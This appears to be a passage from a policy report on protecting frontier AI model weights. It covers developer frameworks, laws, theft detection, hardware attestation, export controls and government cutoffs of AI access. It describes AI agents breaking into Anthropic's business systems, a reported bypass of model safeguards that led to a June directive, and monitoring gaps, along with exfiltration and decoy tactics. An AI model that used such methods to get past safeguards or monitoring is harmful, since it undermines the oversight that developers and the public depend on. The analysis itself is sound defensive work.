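In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, a year or more before the SL5 standard's target date. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

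### What the developers promise

Anthropic activated its own standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. In a report that month, the company described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The measures include limits on outbound traffic and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

That same month the company narrowed the standard's coverage. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Outsiders then argued over whether the exclusion applied to cloud company employees with physical access to the machines. An assessor would need to know this before starting, since cloud companies host much of the hardware.

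Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version dropped this promise and turned some protections, including SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

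Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reason, which is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This resembles the island dyke problem. The policy also suggests a benefit that a club could offer. Developers that all follow a credible shared regime would not need to defend their weights against one another, so each could plan for fewer potential attackers.

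The other four companies set out their positions in frameworks published in 2025. Such documents change often (Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023), so a club could safely use one as its baseline only if it specified a fixed version.

| Company and date | Attacker or level | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 for its own models; SL4 as an industry recommendation | No promise to follow the industry recommendations alone |
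| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" standard of its own, without a RAND level | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Treats SL4 as something the whole field must adopt |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | For the most dangerous models, only as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
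| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated attacker that is not a state | State attackers fall outside the claim |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale, but it recommends security levels for future capabilities and doesn't show which level the company has reached. None of the five companies appears to have published an audit confirming its level.

OpenAI's framework calls for third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and the policy states that the review will not focus on "substantive outcomes". Anthropic must also obtain an external review of its risk report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Under the policy, the reviewers should be expert in testing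 models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from testing a data centre's defences.

Anthropic publishes dated goals and its progress on them, which outsiders can follow. One goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company keeps some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but outsiders largely have to rely on the company's own assessment of its progress.

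### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, control and monitor access to those weights, and encrypt them in storage. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

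California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers set their own security standards. Each must publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, and must then follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Exact promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their wording vague. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the bill passed.

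New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law and similarly requires developers to describe how they protect their weights.

The rules also differ on reporting. Signatories to the European code promise an initial report within five days of learning that someone has stolen weights. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California normally gives them 15 days. All three deadlines run from when the company notices the incident. However, under California's SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service that injured no one might have no duty under that law to report it.

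### Two incidents in October 2026

On 26 October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the data they reached included salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

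Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). It accused the startup of overstating the danger to national security and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice. Both companies have a stake in how serious the breach looks, since Cathedral, a months-old startup valued at $1.4 billion, profits from alarm about security, and Anthropic needs its customers' trust.

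Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. This is decent evidence that the company was watching even its ordinary business systems, though it also implies that the monitoring missed some activity, or at least did not flag it in time. The incident is little evidence about the security of the systems that hold the weights, which a weight-security baseline would cover. Losing a salary list would be a poor reason for a certifier to revoke a member's status.

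The other case involved an insider. On 30 September OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. The company traced it to one of its engineers, dismissed him and called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not explained what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

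According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, OpenAI believes the device had been in place for about two days before it was found. That is quick, but the room had no camera at the time. The complaint alleges that footage from elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to be there. Investigators looked for him in the footage only after someone had found the device.

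OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A microphone can't copy a weight file, but it can pick up the techniques behind a model, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate set of five levels for protecting them. They note that a brief conversation can reveal some of these techniques. A developer could therefore satisfy every rule about weights and still lose much of its lead if its meetings were overheard. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in 2024, did include regular sweeps for listening devices.

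### Why a theft can go unnoticed

A developer has to move weights around to use them. It copies them between storage and the many machines that answer users' requests, and researchers load them for experiments. A theft can look like one more of these transfers, especially if the thief is an employee with permission to make them. The security team then has to notice that the transfer had the wrong purpose, which is harder than noticing that someone without permission made it.

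Monitoring also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for keeping comprehensive central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic is unusually open about this gap, and a certifier should be careful not to punish it for that while assuming that companies that disclose less have no such gaps.

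The size of the weights file gives the defender the best chance of noticing a theft. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could move 2 terabytes of weights out in about 27 minutes. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives staff time to investigate. This works only if the limit covers every route out and someone reads the alerts.

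Developers can also plant decoys. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone tried to open them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these files, so the alarm would rarely be false. A decoy can catch an intruder who is still searching for the real weights, but not an employee who already knows which file is real.

After the theft, the owner may learn nothing more. A criminal might sell the model or demand a ransom, but an intelligence service has strong reason to keep quiet, and its engineers could use the model to improve their own without showing it to anyone. The owner might recognise its model's behaviour in a rival's product, but a rival can produce similar behaviour by training on the model's public outputs.

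A clean record is therefore poor evidence of good security. As an invented example, suppose half of a club's members are careful, with a 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, half are careless, with a 20 per cent chance, and victims notice one theft in four. After a year without a reported theft, the probability that a given member is careful rises from 50 per cent to only 51. Ten clean years raise it to about 61. A staged break-in provides stronger evidence. If 10 per cent of careful members and 60 per cent of careless ones would fail it, a single pass raises the probability from 50 to 69 per cent.

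### What an inspection can and can't measure

An inspector looks at precautions and infers how well they would stop an attacker. In some fields, experience supports this kind of inference. Insurers, for example, know roughly how much a sprinkler system reduces fire damage because many buildings burn every year. Nobody has comparable figures for weight theft, so RAND had to rely largely on expert judgement about which precautions would stop which attackers.

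Staged attacks can partly check how well a developer protects its weights. A hired team of ten with a few months and a million dollars is close to RAND's description of the attacker at SL3, so a certifier could test that level fairly directly. It can't do the same for SL5, the top level, because no contractor has a billion dollars and tools years ahead of published research, and an intelligence agency that does have them may not want to reveal them to a company's security team. Withstanding a weaker attack is some evidence of good security, but it doesn't show that a developer meets SL5.

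A company can also have a precaution in its policy but fail to apply it everywhere it is needed. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. These filters guard against misuse, not theft, but weight security could fail in the same way. An assessor who read the policy or tested the public product would have found the filters in place. To find the gap, the assessor would have needed a complete list of the routes to the model, and Anthropic itself seems to have overlooked one.

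Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report. A certifier would want to encourage such self-reporting, as with defence contractors that report their own data spills.

### What hardware attestation could add

Some modern processors can produce signed evidence of which software they are running, a feature called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a protected program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone can then check the signature remotely to confirm that a genuine chip is running exactly that program.

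In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released an open standard that applies this to weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest works. The developer hands over the weights in encrypted form, together with signed conditions for opening them. When the customer's machine wants to run the model, it requests a challenge from a server called a key broker. The processor then signs evidence that ties the challenge to the program's fingerprint and to that particular launch, and the graphics chip does the same if the developer requires it. Because each challenge works only once, a machine can't pass by replaying an old answer. The broker checks the signatures and checks that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. It sends a decryption key only if everything matches the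 conditions, and only that program can open the key.

Such a system would let a club check members at every launch instead of once a year, so a member couldn't improve its security for an inspection and then let it lapse. Unlike ordinary expulsion, it would also let the developer stop releasing keys, so that a decertified member could no longer open its encrypted file.

There is still little evidence that it works. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange inside one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its test suite passes 91 checks but skips the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. The demonstration therefore shows that the protocol's logic is sound, but not whether a given machine is secure.

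An attacker who extracts the secret key from a chip can produce signatures that look exactly like genuine ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and OPAQUE acknowledges them. Attestation is therefore more reliable against a remote thief than against the owner of the building, who may be the careless or dishonest member the club wants to guard against. It also can't show whether the staff are loyal. *Open Questions* does not settle whether attestation can cover the training and study of large models as well as their everyday use.

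Anthropic has built a related tool, inference verification, that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. The company now signs all its internal token traffic, and has caught one harmless fault that way. The tool would help detect tampering with a model, but not a copy running somewhere else.

### What an assessor can verify today

An assessor with full access to a developer's systems could already test a good part of a baseline.

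| Part of the baseline | What an assessor can do now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Compare the developer's register with a search of its storage | Copies outside the systems searched |
| Who can read them | List the permissions, then try to open the files from an ordinary account | Whether the people with permission are honest |
| Two-person approval | Ask one employee to try without the other | Exceptions granted in a hurry |
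| Limits on outbound data | Send out a dummy file of the same size and time it | Routes nobody thought to test |
| Monitoring | Stage a theft of decoy weights and see who notices, and when | Whether a more skilled thief would be noticed |
| Approved hardware and software | Check attestation from the machines that support it | Physical attacks on the chips; machines without the feature |
| No past theft | Search the surviving logs | Almost everything, if the thief was good |
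| Resistance to a state's best effort | Review the design with people who know such attacks | Whether they are right |

The first five rows need no new technology, and they cover much of SL1 to SL3. Most of them produce a result that the member and the certifier can both see, such as a dummy file that got out or an alarm that did not sound, so a club could base a penalty on it with little argument. For SL4 and SL5, an assessor can confirm that particular precautions exist, but can still only give an opinion on whether they would stop an attack by a state.

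Access is a bigger obstacle than technique. A developer has to let the assessor run these tests on live systems, and the resulting file would describe the developer's weaknesses, like the audit of the Austrian service that ended up in a newspaper. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP's assessors. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who should pay for it.

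## First uses: AI access made conditional or withdrawn

In January 2025 the US government published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have required outside assessors to check every year how certain data centres abroad guarded model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. Governments have since restricted or withdrawn access to AI several times, but for other reasons.

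### Chips and weights by country

The Diffusion Rule controlled advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a first tier of 18 American allies that could buy chips almost without restriction. Most of the world fell into a second tier, where each country had a cap on chips. The US government would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, shows that the first tier included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but only ten of the EU's 27 members. Austria, Poland and Portugal were in the second tier.

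The cap for a second-tier country through 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as many. A company was exempt from the cap if it became a validated end-user, the status that the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China later lost. With "national" status, a company could have installed the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a single country by 2027, and none would have counted towards that country's cap.

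"Universal" status was for companies based in the United States or a first-tier country. According to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one approval would have let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and first-tier countries, and could have put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

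Losing its status would have seriously hurt a company planning a very large data centre, which would then have had to compete for a share of its host country's 50,000 chips. A small buyer had less to fear because, outside the embargoed countries, it could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

### Conditions for storing weights

The control on weights initially covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, so its scope would have shrunk as open-weight models improved. A company based outside the first tier could expect BIS to refuse it a licence for controlled weights. A company based in a first-tier country could store them in most other countries if the data centre met the rule's security conditions.

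Those conditions required a data centre to meet the federal catalogue of security controls to a standard consistent with FedRAMP's High level, plus nine further controls. An assessor had to attest to this every year and make the result available to BIS. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and have already completed the certification of a High-level cloud service.

FedRAMP would have had no say in the decision. BIS would have used FedRAMP's baseline and assessors but not its reviewers, and the rule did not give assessors a private channel to BIS like the one they have had with FedRAMP.

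The rule also applied the foreign-ownership tests from the manual for American defence contractors to data-centre companies. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a roving guard or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and run a programme to detect disloyal staff.

The rule required the weights to be stored on separate machines that held no other organisation's data. The company had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send out information and cap it at that speed. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that speed, the connection could accept only a narrow set of requests, such as questions for the model to answer.

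A 2-terabyte file takes six months to send at about 1 megabit a second, so the 10-megabit connection in the earlier example would have needed the extra restriction. The idea resembles the slow connections in the SL5 design, but the rule did not require a physical limit. An assessor could have tested much of this by trying to send out a dummy file, which made the conditions fairly practical to enforce.

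However, according to BIS (2025), companies would not have had to meet the security conditions until a year after the rule's publication, although most of the rule's other requirements applied after 120 days. The exemption for published weights also left a large gap, because the rule expressly allowed developers to publish their weights, after which they would no longer have had to protect them.

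### How a data centre could lose its status

BIS could revoke a company's validated end-user status, in one country or worldwide, if the company broke the conditions or refused to cooperate with the bureau's checks. It could also deny the company chips or licences. This gave BIS some room to start with a smaller penalty, but the rule did not assign penalties to particular failures.

Companies had to tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement. They had to report the theft of chips in transit within 30 days, but the rule set no specific deadline for reporting stolen weights.

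BIS could also revoke a company's status if the United States or the host country ended the agreement between them. A data centre with perfect security could therefore have lost its status because of a diplomatic dispute, much as South Korean chipmakers lost easy access to Japanese chemicals.

The provisions that AGORA reproduces require no warning before revocation and no published evidence. They include no appeal, corrective action plan or procedure for regaining the status. A data centre that found and reported a fault would have had to trust BIS to respond reasonably.

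### What replaced the rule

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its obligations were due to begin. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with regulation. The rule remained on the books for another 18 months, which left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

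BIS came close to publishing a replacement rule early in 2026. It sent the rule for White House review on 26 February but withdrew it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In an earlier description of the rule, officials had promised a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI abroad.

The US government also attached security conditions to particular sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both met security and reporting requirements. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that the bureau would review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, subject to security requirements.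 Such conditions can be strict, but other buyers learn little from them about what they would need to do.

A general rule finally took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for weights. The new rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A data centre could stay below this threshold by choosing its customers carefully, even if it guarded weights badly.

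Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat of exclusion is conditional, since a data centre can avoid it by getting a licence or, presumably, by dropping the customers.

The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers would divert them. The change resembled removing these countries, including US treaty ally Thailand, from a whitelist. BIS made the rule public only three days before it took effect, though it exempted some shipments already in transit and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Qualifying American companies in the five countries are exempt, so the burden falls mostly on local and other foreign buyers, including those that have never diverted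 a chip.

BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A country that wants its easier access back may therefore have to persuade officials outside the export-control bureau.

### Trusted partners

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order covers models with advanced hacking abilities because these can help defenders find flaws in their systems but also help attackers exploit them.

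Under the order, officials develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency then consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Rosen and O'Brien write in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the government can also help the developer choose those partners.

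Officials had until 1 August to establish the framework. A version of the process was already in use by late June, when a developer other than Anthropic released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer had told the government which partners were taking part, and it called the arrangement a short-term step.

A small group of trusted partners gets access to a model before its general release. A bank or power company in this group can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same model. This advantage ends at general release, so a partner would lose little if it were removed late in the early-access period. Removal would be a stronger threat if developers kept releasing strong models in stages, because the company would also miss early access to the next one.

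There appears to be no published procedure for removing a trusted partner and no published security baseline that partners must maintain. The developer supplies the access and could presumably end it under its contract. The government may also be able to keep a company off the list next time. A company that lost its place would then find it hard to tell who made the decision, or why.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, criticises the order because outsiders can't examine the classified threshold that defines access. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a published test of hacking abilities might help attackers choose a model. That case is weaker for the rules on partners, since FedRAMP publishes its security rules without revealing each service's weaknesses.

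### The June directive

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's foreign employees. Mythos 5 was a restricted model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model in the same class, for general use.

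Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers lost access because of an order that did not apply to them. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to avoid this, and most online services have no reason to collect it.

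The reported trigger was another American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to hacking abilities Anthropic had tried to block. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too. No one reported that the weights had been stolen.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written soon afterwards, notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence to deal with a particular customer, usually a Chinese chipmaker, but it had never used such a letter so broadly.

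On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

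The order in which the government restored access fits the prediction that it is hard to keep excluding a member others depend on. Organisations that needed Mythos 5 to protect infrastructure got access back first. Foreign companies that defended similar infrastructure had to wait until the directive ended.

### Did the government have the power?

The first letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military-intelligence users a factual basis.

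The firm questions how far these powers extend. Under the 2018 Act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify that item. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but this would have been the first control on a model itself.

A second difficulty was that Anthropic's foreign users sent requests to the model over the internet and received answers, but did not receive the model itself. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, export controls did not cover remote use of software if the user did not receive the underlying code or technology. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Finally, the directive covered every foreigner, whereas the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries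 and users.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The directive ended so quickly that a court may never rule on that argument.

BIS chose a more cautious legal route in its November rule on chips. It required a licence for the chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will rent significant computing power to companies based in embargoed countries, rather than simply declaring remote computing an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely reversing it. For a government that wants to make AI access conditional, controlling hardware is probably easier to defend in court than controlling a model's answers.

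### Who learned what from the directive

As a penalty, the directive could not have encouraged users to take more care, because a foreign hospital with excellent security lost access at the same moment as a careless one. The chance of exclusion did not depend on what a member had done, so *q* and *f* were equal in the theory.

The directive gave Anthropic a much clearer incentive, since the company lost all use of two new products and could work on the weakness. But other developers could not tell from the directive how strong their safeguards had to be. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what the threat was, what steps would remove it and how likely other companies' models were to face similar restrictions. The White House and Anthropic began working on a way to grade the severity of such flaws, which could make it easier to predict when a flaw will trigger restrictions.

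The directive may also have encouraged other developers to stay close to the government. RUSI points out that early review is voluntary on paper, but that by issuing the directive the government reminded companies that it can require what they do not offer. A developer might respond by improving its safeguards, which would directly reduce the original danger, or by sharing its models earlier or improving its relations with officials, which would not.

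Allies learned that they could lose a leading model overnight. Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty, and British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" advanced model. The directive gave supporters of these projects a good argument, but it did not cause the projects, which were too large to have been conceived in a few days. If they succeed, American developers' customers will have better alternatives, as South Korean buyers of hydrogen fluoride did after Japan's export controls. A competitive AI model is much harder to build than a chemical plant, though, and the most likely substitutes in the short run are freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese.

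### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the US government. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from defence work.

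Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about two versions of the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the versions rested on different laws, and that in August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

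The government's concern has some merit, because an army that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't change the model's behaviour during a war. But any company that runs its own closed model can influence it. Anthropic differs from its competitors in that it refused the Pentagon's terms, so other suppliers will probably conclude that agreeing to the military's terms protects their status better than improving their security would.

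The appeals court's reasoning is also in tension with weight security. The Pentagon could limit a developer's influence by running its own copy of the model on machines the developer cannot access, but that would create another copy for a thief to steal. A developer that keeps every copy under its own control can protect the weights more easily, but its customers have less independence.

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. OpenAI and Google were pursuing their own agreements with the American national security establishment. The ease of switching explains why this exclusion lasted for months, while the June directive, which also cut off organisations that defend infrastructure, began to loosen after two weeks.

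### Europe's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

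The law provides more procedure than any of the American measures. Under Article 93, the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter, much like a corrective action plan. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

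Weak protection of model weights could lead the Commission to act, since the AI Act's cybersecurity duty covers the most capable models. As with adequacy decisions, however, the Commission will probably hesitate to cut off something that European companies rely on. It will probably try a fine or a binding promise first, since either would disrupt European users much less than losing a model.

### No penalty yet for weak protection of weights

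None of these six measures has led a government to withdraw access because someone failed to protect model weights. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed this and the EU's law may allow it, but no public case has tested either. The three measures that restricted or withdrew access responded to the possible diversion of chips and computing power, a way around a model's safeguards, and a dispute over military use. They show that a government can cut off AI access quickly, even from a leading developer, but they provide no direct evidence that the threat of losing access would make anyone guard weights better.

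| Measure | Benefit | Trigger | Notice | Evidence disclosed | Appeal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Chips for large data centres; storage of weights abroad | Breach of the conditions, or the end of an agreement between governments | None required | None required | None set out | None set out |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips without a licence | Risk of diversion; significant computing for companies from embargoed countries | Three days for new licence duties; 90 days for existing data centres | General concerns about diversion and remote access | Public comments until January 2027 | Apply for a licence |
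| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Early access to powerful models | No published trigger for removal | No published rule | Threshold for models is classified | No published procedure | No published procedure |
| Anthropic directive, June 2026 | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reported way around safeguards | Effectively none | No evidence published at the time | A customer's lawsuit | Some partners after 14 days; everyone after 18 |
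| Supply-chain designation, from February 2026 | Defence work | Dispute over limits on military use | A dispute over terms came first | Arguments in court | Conflicting rulings on two designations | Appeals ruling still stood in mid-November |
| EU AI Act powers, from August 2026 | Access to the EU market | Breach of the Act or a serious risk | Dialogue possible first | Findings from documents and tests, under published powers | EU courts | Repairs or binding promises |

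## Design analysis: a weight-security standard for companies and for allies

A standard that threatened to withdraw AI access over badly guarded weights would depend on what each member has to lose, which differs between companies and states. A developer holds weights itself, while an allied state usually only hosts them in a company-run data centre, so the state's part of the baseline would be to pass laws, vet people and let inspectors in. For both, a realistic baseline today is about Security Level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, because assessors can already test most of the precautions it requires.

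### What a company could lose

| Benefit | Who could withdraw it | What the company would do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | The agency that buys | Sell to businesses, the public and other governments |
| Chips | Chipmakers, or a government through licensing | Use the chips it has, rent more or design its own |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller hosts | Change hosts or build data centres |
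| Shared threat information | Other developers; intelligence agencies | Pay security firms, and hear of new attacks later |
| Insurance | Insurers | Bear its own losses |

Government contracts are the easiest of these to make conditional, because an agency can choose its suppliers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules, includes a "procurement gate", which would let companies sell to the government only if they meet certain requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

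The money at stake is also modest. According to the proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work. Google reportedly spent about as much to train one model, Gemini Ultra.

Cutting off a developer's computing capacity would put much more pressure on it, because it could neither train its next model nor serve its current one. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest hosts, all sell their own AI models, so a developer that lost its hosting over security would suspect a commercial motive.

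Competition law is another obstacle. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, but could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. Cloud companies acting together would control something their rivals need, so they would have to follow a fair procedure and have solid evidence of a security failure.

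A government licence would avoid much of this difficulty, because the cloud company would be carrying out the government's decision rather than its own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal under which firms need a licence to train models using more than a set amount of computing, and cloud companies refuse to serve firms without one.

Hosts also need to meet the baseline. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require both developers and the companies that host and run models to secure their systems. A developer could enforce the baseline on hosts without much government help, because it owns the weights, has several hosts to choose from, and can stop sending new models to a careless one.

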